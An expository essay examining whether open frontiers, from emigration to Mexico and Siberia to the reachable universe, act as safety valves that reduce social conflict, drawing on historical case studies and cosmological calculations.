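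Other changes in border policy make a coincidence less likely. Mexicans could enter the United States fairly freely early in the twentieth century, faced repatriation in the late 1920s and 1930s, and could go as guest workers under the Bracero Program from 1942 to 1964 (*Mexican Migration to the United States, 1920 to 1965*, 2015). Mexican officials handed out 4.64 million Bracero contracts. Sellars found further evidence from those years that emigration relieved pressure for reform. Her book *The Politics of Exit* (2026) extends the argument to roughly a century of Mexican history.

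The invented village petition illustrates the two parts of her explanation. First, people who can leave put less effort into a risky campaign at home. Second, their neighbours then expect the campaign to fail, so they give up, including those who could never afford to emigrate. Officials face less pressure, so they do less, which gives more people a reason to leave.

Sellars thinks emigrants who returned after 1929 were important to the movement for land reform. If so, part of the increase in protest came from their return, and closing the border to new emigrants might have had a smaller effect without them.

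Officials could also calm villages in ways unrelated to emigration. Sellars (2025), in *Demobilization Through Inaction*, uses records of more than 4,000 land petitions from 1915 to 1991 to study what happened when the government left them undecided. Villagers who thought they might still get land through official channels had less reason to try something more radical, so people with nowhere to go will not necessarily fight if they still hope to win by waiting.

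### El Salvador after 1969

El Salvador was small and crowded, and a few families owned much of the best land. For decades, poor Salvadorans had moved to neighbouring Honduras, where perhaps 300,000 were living by the late 1960s. Some worked on banana plantations, while others farmed land they had no secure title to. The Honduran government began taking land from Salvadorans to give to its own citizens, and many Salvadorans fled or were expelled. In July 1969 the two countries fought a war, known as the Soccer War because it followed riots at World Cup qualifying matches. After the war, Salvadorans could no longer migrate to Honduras, and tens of thousands had returned home.

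As another test, Sellars compares El Salvador before and after this war. Peasants organised more once leaving became harder, according to the University of Oxford's description of her book. But El Salvador had no equivalent of Mexico's petition system. Frim-Abrams reports Sellars's point that Salvadorans faced severe repression and had no official way to resolve the unrest.

Soldiers and death squads in El Salvador killed peasant organisers through the 1970s, and by 1980 the country was in a civil war that killed about 75,000 people over twelve years. The government began a land reform in 1980, but the killing continued.

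The closed border alone doesn't explain the civil war, which started about a decade later, after the military had rigged the 1972 presidential election and left-wing rebels had won power in Nicaragua. Still, El Salvador shows why losing the option to emigrate is dangerous where the government won't negotiate. Mexico's peasants also became more politically active after they lost that option, but many of them received land.

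Salvadoran migration to Honduras is the closest of these cases to a land frontier. But the land already belonged to another state, which could take it back when its own citizens wanted it.

### Why the studies disagree

One difference between the Swedish and Mexican cases is what people were asking for. A Swedish worker who struck for higher pay might win within weeks. If he lost and emigrated, he had given up little. Mexican villagers could wait years for land, and a family that left in the meantime would probably get nothing. The chance to emigrate therefore made striking safer in Sweden but made a long campaign for land less worthwhile in Mexico.

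An outside option helps people bargain only if the other side would lose something when they take it. Swedish landowners needed labourers and complained when they left, so a threat to leave could win concessions. In Mexico, landowners could repress peasants who organised or encourage them to emigrate, and both helped the landowners keep their estates.

Authoritarian governments seem to understand this. Michel, Miller and Peters argue in *Get Out* that many of them deliberately let their opponents leave, but East Germany was reluctant to let economically valuable people go. A government has reason to keep people whose work it needs, but may help them leave if it only wants them to be quiet.

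The same logic applied to Black Americans in the segregated South, where white landowners needed their labour. Karadja and Prawitz cite Robert Margo's 1991 conclusion that the threat of Black families leaving limited how badly local governments could treat them, including in school spending.

The studies also measure different kinds of conflict. Karadja and Prawitz looked at unions, strikes and votes, while *Emigration and Political Contestation* looks at political violence across countries and finds that more emigration reduces it. Both could be right, because people who can leave may be less likely to take up arms and more likely to join a union. Sweden's labour movement often clashed with employers, but it relied mostly on strikes and votes.

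Even studies of voting disagree about the effects of emigration. Karadja and Prawitz cite research that found it helped an opposition party in Moldova, and other research that found it held back political change in Italy after the 2008 financial crisis. Emigrants can also influence politics after they leave. Wayne State University's announcement, *Professor Duquette-Rury's book out now with University of California Press*, describes how Mexican migrants who pay for roads, schools and clinics in their hometowns can make local governments more accountable.

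*Taking Voice Seriously* offers a way to combine the two views. It accepts that people gain power when leaving is easy, but argues that they can also gain it when leaving is hard, because they then have more reason to act together. If both are true, people may have the least power when leaving is moderately hard, because enough of them can leave to break up a campaign but too few to worry an employer.

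### From a closed border to a closed frontier

Mexico and El Salvador give the best support so far for the idea that protest rises when people can no longer emigrate. If Sellars is right, though, emigration kept the Mexican countryside calmer in the 1920s partly by delaying land reform that peasants wanted and later received. Emigration reduced conflict without removing its cause, and people who couldn't leave waited longer for reform.

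Sweden's experience suggests that a society can use the years when people are free to leave to prepare for the time when they are not. Emigration ended in the 1920s, after the United States introduced quotas and then fell into the Depression. By then Sweden had strong unions, universal suffrage and a Social Democratic Party that had already been in government. The effect of past emigration on labour membership had grown during the First World War, when few people could leave. Karadja and Prawitz suggest that established unions no longer needed the threat of emigration to attract members. They did not test what happened when emigration ended permanently, and Sweden had many other advantages.

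All these people lost access to another country's jobs or land because of a slump, a law or a war. Such changes can happen within months, and governments can undo them, as the United States did when it wanted Mexican workers again in 1942. A land frontier usually fills over decades, which gives people longer to build unions or courts, but governments can't reopen it by issuing work permits once every acre has an owner.

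## Case histories of settler expansion outside the United States

Britain, Russia, Brazil, Canada and Argentina all opened large areas to settlers, and several of their governments hoped this would reduce trouble at home. The cases differ widely in who left, who received the land, what happened to conflict at home and on the frontier, and what followed when good land ran short. They differ largely because governments decided who could use the land and on what terms.

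### Wakefield's price for land

Edward Gibbon Wakefield, who had never visited a colony, developed his theory of colonisation in London's Newgate prison while serving three years for abducting a fifteen-year-old heiress. He thought Britain had too many workers and too much capital for its supply of land, which kept wages and profits low and made the poor dangerous. After farm labourers rioted across southern England in 1830, he wrote pamphlets about rural arson and the threat from the London crowd. He argued that emigration would move workers and capital to places where both could earn more.

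Wakefield also warned that colonial land could be too effective a safety valve. If it was almost free, labourers would start their own farms as soon as they arrived, and nobody would work for wages. His favourite example was Thomas Peel, who took £50,000 and about 300 working people to the Swan River colony in Western Australia in 1829. In Wakefield's telling, they left Peel without a servant to make his bed or fetch him water. Land there was cheap. Settlers received 40 acres for every £3 of assets they brought, and one man got 200 acres for bringing two rabbits. But Peel had also arrived late and managed badly, so cheap land was not his only problem.

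Wakefield's solution was for the government to charge a "sufficient price" for land. Suppose a labourer can save £10 a year and wants 80 acres. At a shilling an acre, he needs £4 and leaves his employer within five months. At £1 an acre, he needs £80 and stays for eight years. The government then spends his £80 on bringing out labourers to replace him, which pays for four people if a passage costs £20.

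Karl Marx devoted a chapter of *Capital* (1867) to Wakefield. He accepted most of Wakefield's analysis and thought it showed that employers in England, too, could find workers only because those workers had no land of their own. He called the sufficient price a ransom that labourers paid for permission to stop working for wages. Wakefield wanted emigration to improve labourers' outside option enough to draw them from Britain, but not enough to let them leave their new employers quickly.

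South Australia, founded in 1836, was the main test. Colonists paid between 12 shillings and £1 an acre for land. Wakefield thought this was too little and broke with the project. The colony nearly went bankrupt, and the British government took full control in 1842. Only about 15,000 colonists lived there by the end of 1840, while Great Britain's population was growing by more than that every month, or over 200,000 a year.

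Far more people left Britain for the United States than emigrated under Wakefield's scheme. Chartism, the mass campaign to give working men the vote, faded after 1848 while emigration was reaching record levels, but trade was also recovering. That makes it hard to say how much emigration calmed Britain, though Wakefield's scheme was plainly too small to have done it.

The royal document that founded South Australia promised that Aboriginal people could keep the land they occupied, but officials sold the Kaurna people's land on the Adelaide plains without a treaty. In New Zealand, a company set up to carry out Wakefield's principles claimed land at Wairau that its Māori owners said they had never sold. When settlers tried to enforce the claim in 1843, the fighting killed 22 of them, including Wakefield's brother Arthur, and at least four Māori.

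South Australian farmers had taken most of the good wheat land by the 1870s. They moved into drier country during a few wet years, and drought ruined many of them in the 1880s, much as it did farmers in Kansas. Australia's largest strikes of the nineteenth century followed in 1890 and 1891, but falling wool prices and the start of a severe depression could explain them even if land was not scarce. After losing those strikes, the unions founded labour parties to contest elections.

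### How open land can lead to serfdom

Wakefield wanted to use prices to keep labourers at work, but a harsher government can forbid them to leave. The economist Evsey Domar built a theory of serfdom on this possibility in a paper he circulated in 1969 as *The Causes of Slavery* and published in 1970 as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. He credited earlier writers, including Wakefield, with the idea.

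The argument is easiest to follow with invented figures:

1. Good land is available everywhere, and farming needs nothing else except labour. A family can grow 100 bushels a year on its own farm.
2. Anyone who wants to hire that family must offer 100 bushels, because they can get that much by themselves. The employer keeps nothing, so the country fills with family farms.
3. The government gives all the land to a favoured class. Peasants can still move, however, and landowners are short of workers. They outbid one another until pay is close to 100 bushels again.
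4. The government forbids peasants to leave. The bidding stops. If a family can survive on 50 bushels, its landlord can take the other 50.

Domar concluded that free land, free peasants, and landowners who do not work cannot all exist in the same country, though any two can. The American North had free land and free farmers. Russia had free land and idle landowners, so its peasants lost their freedom. Where land is scarce, landowners can live on rent while their workers remain free, because the workers have no free land to move to.

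The strict version of Domar's argument leaves out tools, skill and differences in soil. He allowed that someone with unusually good land could pay a hired man properly and still make a profit. But few people could live off hired labor as long as a good worker could save up and start his own farm.

The outside option of open land lets workers demand more, as the indirect valve requires, but it also makes it more profitable to take away their freedom to leave. In the example, controlling a family is worth 50 bushels a year. If the country became so crowded that free labourers accepted 50 bushels, control would be worth nothing. Domar therefore expected serfdom to fade as population grew, with people becoming free "provided they stay poor". Running out of land would then reduce one kind of oppression, nearly the opposite of the safety-valve prediction.

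### Muscovy and England

Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Domar's account of this change comes mainly from the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky. Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania or Sweden in 50 of the 103 years after 1492 and could not pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates and expected peasants to support the soldiers. From 1552 it also conquered the Volga valley, which had better soil. Peasants moved there to escape high taxes, raids and Ivan the Terrible's persecution, leaving the soldiers' estates short of workers. Great landowners then lured away many of the peasants who remained. The soldiers demanded help, and the state gradually ended the peasants' right to move.

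Russian peasants were moving to the frontier, and the government banned them from leaving while there was still plenty of land. Many ran away anyway. The largest peasant revolts of the next two centuries, led by Stepan Razin in 1670 and Yemelyan Pugachev in 1773, both began among Cossacks on the southern and eastern frontiers, where many runaways had settled. The frontier therefore allowed discontented people to organise as well as escape.

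Domar's theory fits Russia well, but he drew it from Russian history, so England after the Black Death is a harder test. The plague arrived in 1348 and killed so many people that land suddenly became plentiful and labour scarce. Landlords had a strong incentive to restore full serfdom, but serfdom kept declining.

Domar first wondered whether landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but the records did not support this, since legal wool exports fell by 27 percent between 1350 and 1400. He then offered a political explanation. Landlords could not unite behind one policy because estates that had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract others, while those that had lost few wanted to stop people leaving. The government made only half-hearted attempts to restrict movement by law. Ordinary workers were in an unusually strong position to bargain, but attempts to hold down wages,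 along with a new poll tax, helped cause the great revolt of 1381.

Domar admitted that free land was neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom, because he had no theory of what governments would do. He also could not explain why the American North had used so few slaves. Later work supports a narrower version of his claim. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie compared 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found more coercion where there was more land per worker, though the effect weakened as land became more abundant. All of these villages already had serfdom, so the result shows that scarce labour can make serfdom harsher, but not whether it turns free people into serfs.

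### Siberia under Stolypin

Russia freed its serfs in 1861 but did not let them move freely. Most had to pay for their land over periods of up to 49 years, and the village commune, which was responsible for the payments, could stop them from leaving. Landowners also wanted to keep cheap labour nearby. The government wavered between settling Russians in Siberia and restricting migration, and many peasants went without permission.

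In 1905 peasants burned manor houses across central Russia. Pyotr Stolypin, who became prime minister the next year, wanted to relieve the shortage of peasant land without breaking up the nobles' estates. His reforms let peasants take personal title to their plots and leave the commune, and his government promoted settlement beyond the Urals. Lenin, then in exile, wrote in *Significance of the Resettlement Scheme* (1913) that landowners regarded resettlement as the opening of a "safety valve". The first three columns below are his figures, and the last is calculated from them.

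| Year | Settlers | Returners as a share of that year's settlers | Approximate number of returners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 39,000 | 10% | 4,000 |
| 1906 | 141,000 | 4% | 6,000 |
| 1907 | 427,000 | 6% | 26,000 |
| 1908 | 665,000 | 6% | 40,000 |
| 1909 | 619,000 | 13% | 80,000 |
| 1910 | 316,000 | 36% | 114,000 |
| 1911 (11 months) | 183,000 | 60% | 110,000 |

Lenin took the last two percentages as proof that the scheme had failed. But the 60 percent figure for 1911 overstates how many settlers gave up, because many who returned that year had left years earlier, during the rush. About as many people returned in 1911 as in 1910, and the percentage rose because fewer were setting out. From 1906 to 1911, about 2.35 million people left and 375,000 returned, or roughly one return for every six departures.

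Settlers returned less often from some places. *The Influence of Natural-Geographic Factor on Resettlement in Siberia* (Dorofeev and Semikolenov, 2012) cites an official report that 1,150,068 people settled on state and crown land in Tomsk province between 1907 and 1913, while 76,529 went back. Donald Treadgold, an American historian who set out to compare Siberia with Turner's frontier, concluded in *The Great Siberian Migration* (1957) that the great majority of settlers stayed and built a richer and more equal society than the one they had left.

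Better-off peasants migrated as well as the poorest. Chernina, Castañeda Dower and Markevich (2014), in *Property rights, land liquidity, and internal migration*, find that the new land titles encouraged migration by letting peasants sell their land to pay for the move. Earlier migrants had usually left their plots to the commune for nothing. According to Steinwedel, in *Resettling People, Unsettling Empire*, Stolypin toured Siberia in 1910 and told the tsar that he had seen rich and poor settlers mixed together.

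The official norm was 15 desyatinas (about 40 acres) of usable land for each male settler, with some forest, but surveyors included land that nobody could farm. The state and the crown tried to lease out their best land. Early arrivals took the good plots, and stronger households ploughed more than their share, leaving less for weaker ones.

The scheme was small compared with rural overpopulation. Dorofeev and Semikolenov give one estimate of 23 million "surplus" peasants in European Russia in 1900, about ten times the number who left in Stolypin's best-known years. Lenin pointed out in 1912 that departures matched or slightly exceeded natural population growth only in the provinces that sent the most people.

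Rural unrest fell after 1907, but resettlement can't be credited with the calm, because Stolypin had also sent troops into the countryside and set up military courts that executed more than a thousand people within months. Settlers who returned from Siberia may even have added to the danger. Komarov, a former forestry official whom Lenin quotes at length, warned that a man who had sold his land and lost everything in Siberia was a threat to any political system. A local leader of the nobility told Komarov that landowners were already moving to town because they feared the peasants.

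Soviet historians later wrote that as many as half a million ruined settlers who had returned home helped bring about the revolutions of 1917. Nobody has shown that they played a special part, and by then three years of war had given nearly every peasant family a grievance. That year peasants across Russia seized the nobles' estates, which Stolypin's scheme had been designed to protect.

Siberia's old residents and Kazakh herders clashed with the newcomers, and the worst violence came in Central Asia. In one largely nomadic region there, 240,000 Russian and Ukrainian settlers made up nearly 23 percent of the population, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. The settlers had taken much of the herders' grazing land. When the government tried to conscript Central Asians for war work in 1916, a revolt broke out, and troops and settlers brutally suppressed it.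 A reviewer of Edward Sokol's *The Revolt of 1916 in Russian Central Asia* thinks about 150,000 people died. Many died of hunger and disease while fleeing to China. Treadgold thought Russia treated Siberia's native peoples better than the United States treated Native Americans, but he recognised the steppe as an exception.

Some officials had foreseen the shortage of land. The minister of agriculture visited Siberia in 1895 and reported that suitable land was fairly limited and settlers would fill it within a few years. In 1914 an engineer told the government that it had used up all the land in Tomsk province that was ready for farming. Only marsh and semi-desert remained, and both needed expensive work first. The Siberian frontier was full only for peasants with a horse and little money, and forty years later the Soviet government used tractors to plough huge areas of dry grassland in Siberia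 and Kazakhstan.

### The Amazon instead of land reform

Brazil's military government also tried to help landless people without dividing large estates. In 1970 President Emílio Médici visited the drought-stricken Northeast, where a few families owned much of the good land, and soon announced a highway through the Amazon. Under the slogan "land without men for men without land", the government planned to settle 100,000 families on 100-hectare plots along the road within a few years.

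By the end of 1974 officials had settled fewer than 8,000 families. Much of the soil was poor, malaria was common, and rain made side roads impassable for months. Many settlers came from the South, where mechanized soybean farms were replacing small farmers, rather than from the Northeast. The government then turned to large cattle ranches, which it supported with tax breaks. Small farmers kept arriving anyway and often settled on land that others claimed.

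In *Titles, Conflict, and Land Use* (1999) and related papers, the economists Lee Alston, Gary Libecap and Bernardo Mueller blamed the resulting violence on a contradiction in Brazilian law. The civil code protected anyone with a valid title, but the constitution let the government take land that the owner was not using productively and give it to landless families.

Suppose a rancher owns 3,000 hectares of mostly untouched forest. If squatters occupy it and hold on long enough, the land-reform agency may buy out the rancher and give them the land. The squatters therefore gain from a dispute serious enough to attract officials. The rancher gains from driving them out before officials arrive, and from clearing forest to make the land look productive. Both sides have a reason to use force, even when there is plenty of forest nearby.

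Alston, Libecap and Mueller tested this account with census data and a Catholic organisation's records of violent land disputes in Pará, a large Amazonian state. They concluded that giving land to people who invaded it could encourage more invasions and violence. In 1996 police killed 19 landless protesters at Eldorado dos Carajás, also in Pará. People in Brazil fought over unclear ownership on a frontier that was still open, rather than simply over a shortage of land.

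The effect at home is harder to judge because the countryside was already quiet when the highway opened. The army had crushed the Northeast's peasant leagues after seizing power in 1964. In 1981 landless families camped beside a road in Rio Grande do Sul, in the far south, and demanded farms. The government offered them land in the distant north and west, where earlier settlers had been miserable. Some accepted, but many refused to move and kept demanding land nearby. Their campaign helped to create the national landless workers' movement three years later.

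Indigenous people already lived on the "land without men". Road builders reached the Panará people in 1973, and disease reduced them from several hundred to 79 within about two years. Brazil's national truth commission later estimated that government action or neglect had killed at least 8,350 Indigenous people between 1946 and 1988, though settlement did not cause all of these deaths.

### Prairie and pampas

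Canada's prairies and Argentina's pampas make a closer comparison. Both were flat grasslands that filled with European immigrants in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, sold wheat to Britain, and relied heavily on British investment. They differed mainly in who got the land.

From 1872, Canada offered settlers 160 acres for a $10 fee and three years' residence. Railways and the Hudson's Bay Company held large areas, and about four in ten homesteaders never got title to their land. Still, most prairie farms belonged to the families who worked them. Argentina's government paid for its conquest of the southern pampas partly by selling the land in advance, in blocks of 2,500 hectares or more, and a few hundred buyers got most of it. Immigrants, many of them Italian, usually farmed as tenants for a few years, then had to sow the land with cattle feed and move on.

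Argentina had homestead laws too, but the government hardly applied them. *The Myth of the Frontier* (García-Jimeno and Robinson 2011) cites cases from the Paraná basin, Neuquén and La Pampa in which settlers struggled to keep land they had opened up, because officials broke promises or powerful local people abused them. Argentine tenants were not necessarily miserable, since wages were high enough to draw millions of people across the Atlantic and the country was one of the world's richest in 1913.

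Conflicts in Argentina and Canada developed differently as good land became scarce. In 1912 tenants around Alcorta, in Argentina's Santa Fe province, refused to plant until landlords lowered rents and lengthened leases, and they won some concessions. In 1921 and 1922 the Argentine army shot hundreds of striking ranch workers, perhaps as many as 1,500, on the sheep estates of Patagonia. Canadian farmers were also angry, mostly at railways, banks and grain dealers, and they formed cooperatives and a party that became the second largest in the federal parliament in 1921. Canada's most famous strike, in Winnipeg in 1919, involved about 30,000 workers and ended after police killed two people.

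Voting rights may explain part of the difference. Canada required homesteaders to become British subjects before they received title, which allowed the men to vote. Most immigrant tenants in Argentina never became citizens, so politicians could ignore them.

Both governments took the land from its inhabitants, and more equal ownership among settlers did not make settlement fair to the people it displaced. Argentina's army killed more than a thousand Indigenous people in its campaigns from 1878 to 1885 and captured many thousands, handing some of them over as servants and labourers. Canada signed treaties with the prairie nations in the 1870s, then withheld food during a famine to force people onto reserves. After the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, and some Cree fought back in 1885, the government hanged the Métis leader Louis Riel and eight Indigenous men.

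### Frontiers in twenty-one countries

García-Jimeno and Robinson asked whether Turner's frontier thesis holds across the Americas. They estimated how much of each of 21 countries was frontier in about 1850, counting land with fewer than two people per square mile where they had population data and relying on historical maps elsewhere. The frontier covered 72.5 percent of the United States, 85.3 percent of Canada and at least 74.8 percent of Brazil. Only Haiti and El Salvador clearly had none. Frontiers were common across the Americas, so having one cannot by itself explain why the United States turned out differently from Latin America.

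They suspected that politics at the time of settlement explained the difference. A small elite that already controlled the government could give frontier land to its friends and become stronger. To test this, they used a score from 1 to 7 for how far other institutions limited the ruler's power in 1850. Nine countries scored 1. The United States and Canada scored 7, though Canada's figure dates from 1867.

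The results for income per person in 2007 fit the theory. In countries with a score of 1, each extra ten percentage points of frontier was associated with an income about $200 lower. The same increase was associated with about $1,000 more at a score of 2 and about $6,900 more at a score of 7. The difference across scores is statistically strong, but the small loss at a score of 1 is much less certain.

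The frontier did not seem to harm democracy anywhere. From 1900 to 2007, a larger frontier was associated with more democracy, especially where rulers had faced limits in 1850. After 1950, those early limits no longer clearly changed the frontier's effect. The results for income inequality were inconclusive.

Twenty-one countries is a small sample, and the only two that scored 7 are also by far the richest, which could have happened for many other reasons. The score is also a rough proxy for who received the land. García-Jimeno and Robinson say that only Costa Rica and Colombia in Latin America enforced anything like a homestead law, but both scored 3, while Honduras scored 5. Their results support the idea that institutions shaped the frontier's effects, but don't show that a well-governed frontier reduced conflict, because they did not count strikes, revolts or wars.

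### Webb's four-hundred-year boom

Walter Prescott Webb, the historian of the Great Plains, treated all these frontiers as one. In *The Great Frontier* (1952), he described western Europe in 1500 as a crowded "metropolis" of about 100 million people, or nearly 27 per square mile. Europeans then gained some 20 million more square miles in the Americas, Australasia and southern Africa. By his reckoning, this lowered the density of the whole area to under five people per square mile, and population growth did not bring it back to the 1500 level until about 1930.

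Webb thought the extra land had produced a single boom lasting four centuries. Gold, silver and furs brought profits faster than farms and ranches did. Individualism, capitalism and democracy developed during the boom, and he doubted they could survive unchanged without it. He expected people in a crowded world to depend more on governments and large organisations.

He counted the new lands as almost empty, although tens of millions of people had lived in the Americas before Europeans arrived. European ships also carried about 12.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic during the boom. Many were taken to places where land was abundant and planters could not find enough free workers, as Domar's theory predicts.

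The boom did not bring peace to Europe. The Thirty Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars took place during it, and the Seven Years' War began partly in a dispute over the Ohio valley. The two world wars came around the time Webb thought the frontier was closing, which might seem to support him, but after 1945 western Europe had one of the most peaceful and prosperous periods in its history, most of it after Webb wrote. New technology, trade and the threat of nuclear war also changed conditions in those years, so the history of the West as a whole is only one observation, with far too many possible causes.

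### What a handful of cases can establish

A few cases can disprove a claim that something always happens. Muscovy shows that open land doesn't always make workers free, and England after the Black Death shows that plentiful land doesn't always lead to serfdom. The Amazon shows that people may fight over land long before it runs out.

The same cases can't show how much a typical frontier raises or lowers conflict. Historians write about them because their frontiers were large and dramatic. All five countries had a frontier, so none can show what would have happened without one. Even Canada and Argentina differed in much more than land policy. For example, Canada was part of the British Empire and had a longer record of elected government, and either difference could explain why its disputes were less deadly.

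The cases are more useful for showing how a safety valve can fail. Stolypin and Médici both used distant land to avoid dividing estates at home, but in both countries the demand for those estates survived. Emigration from Mexico likewise postponed land reform without ending the demand for it. Sweden's workers built strong unions while they could still emigrate. Prairie farmers similarly organised through cooperatives and voting, but Russian peasants had little chance to do so because the tsar's government restricted their organisations and their parliament.

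The existing inhabitants lost land in all of these expansions, often with great loss of life. That fits Grandin's argument about displaced conflict, but as with the American West, nobody has measured how much violence settlement prevented at home.

A barrier stopped Muscovy's peasants, like Mexico's emigrants after 1929, from leaving while the land they wanted was still plentiful. In any bargain that depends on unclaimed resources, a weaker party could lose access to those resources long before they are all claimed.

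## Physical calculations: when and how the reachable universe is fully claimed

Faster ships could enlarge a space frontier, much as tractors enlarged Siberia's, but the speed of light and the expansion of space limit how far any ship can go. Estimates of when the frontier would close range from the next few millennia to trillions of years from now, depending on what "close" means.

### Why there is a limit

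The space between groups of galaxies is stretching, and the stretching has been speeding up for about six billion years. Cosmologists call the unknown cause dark energy. In their standard model, its density stays constant, and in the long run the distance between any two groups doubles about every 12 billion years. A gap of 17.3 billion light-years will then widen by one light-year each year, as fast as light can close it, so a ship that sets out across a wider gap will never arrive.

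Expansion has not yet settled into that pattern. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the present limit at 16.5 billion light-years. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside it, fewer than 5 percent of those in the observable universe.

On average, three more galaxies pass out of reach every year, or about one part in 5 billion of the total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20 percent. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved a civilisation's chance of surviving until launch by just one part in 5 billion. There is therefore plenty of time, physically, to agree on how to share the galaxies, though fear of a rival may still create pressure to hurry.

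### What ships could reach

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked how hard it would be to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. Their probes carry a 30-gram machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself. To power the launch, robots take apart Mercury and turn it into solar collectors. Each new collector provides energy for more mining, so the whole job takes about 31 years. Their most energy-intensive launch plan then needs about six hours of the sun's output.

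If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, the same plan would take about 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that self-replicating machines and the necessary AI could plausibly arrive within a few millennia. They considered their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable. They thought ten times as much coarse dust would make it difficult even to leave our own group of galaxies.

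The table gives their distances for probes that accelerate once and then coast. The light-speed figure comes from Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), and the last column is calculated from the distances.

| Launch speed | Farthest reach (billion parsecs) | Bright galaxies within reach | Share of the volume reachable at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1.24 | 116 million | 2% |
| 80% | 2.33 | 762 million | 12% |
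| 99% | 4.09 | 4.13 billion | 65% |
| Light speed | 4.71 | – | 100% |

A parsec is 3.26 light-years, so 4.71 billion parsecs is about 15.4 billion light-years. Ord's limit is slightly larger because he used different estimates of how fast space is expanding.

The expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts, so a probe launched at half light speed gets only 26 percent as far as light does. Because volume depends on the cube of distance, it can reach only about 2 percent of the volume that light can (0.26³ ≈ 0.02). Sandberg calculates that a probe that kept stopping to refuel and regain its speed could reach up to 2.36 billion parsecs, about half as far as light. That would put about an eighth of light's volume within reach, nearly seven times as much as a single launch can reach.

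A civilisation limited to single launches at half light speed would therefore run out of new galaxies to reach with 98 percent of the volume untouched. Anyone who later built faster ships could claim galaxies beyond that limit.

### Four dates for the closing

The closing of a space frontier could mean any of four events:

1. Someone launches probes that no latecomer can overtake.
2. The probes arrive.
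3. Expansion cuts the groups of galaxies off from one another.
4. The owners use up what they have.

**Launch.** Sandberg shows that if the first probe travels a distance L at speed v₁, a faster one at speed v₂ can leave up to L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) later and still arrive first. Suppose the target is a billion light-years away and the first probe flies at 99 percent of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of space, a rival at 99.9 percent could leave nine million years later and get there first. After about ten million years, not even light could get there first.

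A launch at half light speed would decide much less, since a rival traveling at 99 percent could leave 990 million years later and still catch up. The decisive launch therefore comes when ships are close to their top speed, regardless of any earlier races. If Armstrong and Sandberg are roughly right about the technology, that launch could happen within a few thousand years.

A launch closes the frontier only if the probes can hold what they reach. Sandberg assumes that they can, because an owner able to turn matter into energy could destroy a galaxy's resources rather than surrender them. An invader would then have used up resources on the attack and gained nothing. Without that assumption, an owned galaxy might still be worth taking, so it would not count as fully claimed.

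Armstrong and Sandberg also point out that a persecuted group could flee into space so fast, and to somewhere so remote, that its rulers could never catch it. But rulers who wanted to prevent this could send "police probes" to most of the universe first, even if they had no other use for it. Like Muscovy's ban on peasants leaving, the probes would close the frontier to stop people from escaping.

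**Arrival.** Ord calculates that ships travelling at light speed would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90 percent within 60 billion and 99 percent within 100 billion. Stars would still be burning nearly everywhere the ships arrived. The delay between launch and arrival could be millions of times longer than human history so far. People who missed the launch would lose their outside option in those galaxies at the start of this delay, when nearly all of the galaxies were still empty.

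Ord estimates that after about 150 billion years, groups of galaxies will be causally separated, meaning that they can no longer affect one another. He cites other estimates of 100 and 175 billion years. Ships travelling at 2 percent of light speed could no longer leave our own group after about 80 billion years. Gravity will hold that group's 55 or so galaxies together, but everything else will be out of reach.

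For most galaxies, contact with Earth ends much earlier. A ship that travels more than half of the 16.5 billion light-years can never return or send a message back. About seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that halfway point, so people on Earth could send settlers there but never learn what they did.

Separation also limits conflict, because galaxy groups that can't exchange ships or signals can't fight. Ord notes that a disaster in one group could no longer spread to the others. Rivals within the same group could still reach each other, and they could run out of nearby territory very early, since fast ships could cross our own group in several million years.

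**Exhaustion.** New stars will keep forming for at least a trillion years, and the smallest stars burn for trillions. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), conclude that if dark energy is constant, every civilisation must eventually end, however careful it is. This is the latest of the four dates and probably the least relevant to bargaining, because by then every galaxy could have had an owner for more than a trillion years.

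### The frontier falls behind long before it closes

An open frontier can still grow too slowly to relieve anyone. Suppose ships spread out in all directions from one point at a constant speed v. After t years, they have covered a sphere of radius vt and volume (4/3)πv³t³. That volume is growing by 4πv³t² a year, a proportional growth rate of 3/t.

Faster ships claim a bigger sphere, but the percentage growth in its volume depends only on how long the expansion has lasted. The sphere is growing 3 percent a year after 100 years and only 0.3 percent a year after 1,000 years.

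A population that grows 2 percent a year starts growing faster than the frontier when 3/t falls to 0.02, which is in year 150. One that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of about 69 percent, so it passes the frontier's growth rate after a little more than four years. People can't multiply that fast, but software that copies itself might for a while.

The table follows the 2 percent case, with every quantity set to 1 in year 100.

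| Year | Territory | Population | Territory per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 8 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 27 | 52 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 125 | 2,755 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 55 million | 0.00002 |

Territory per person peaks around year 150 and then falls, although the ships claim more new space each year than the year before. By year 1,000 they have travelled at most 1,000 light-years, a small fraction of the way across the Milky Way, and each person has about 1/55,000 of the territory a person had in year 100. Nearly all of the reachable universe is still unclaimed. If open territory reduces conflict by giving each person more territory over time, that effect ends billions of years before the unclaimed territory runs out.

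The calculation assumes that resources fill space evenly, which is wrong early in the expansion. The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so a population doubling every year would outgrow its territory before the first ship reached another star. The Milky Way is a fairly flat disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, territory grows at a proportional rate of roughly 2/t instead. Beyond the galaxy, the frontier crosses millions of light-years with very little in them.

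Matter is spread fairly evenly only over distances of about 300 million light-years or more. By the time ships have travelled that far, their territory is growing by about one part in 100 million a year. Later, the expansion of space makes each new galaxy harder to reach, and the annual growth rate falls below 3/t, where t is the number of years since the ships set out.

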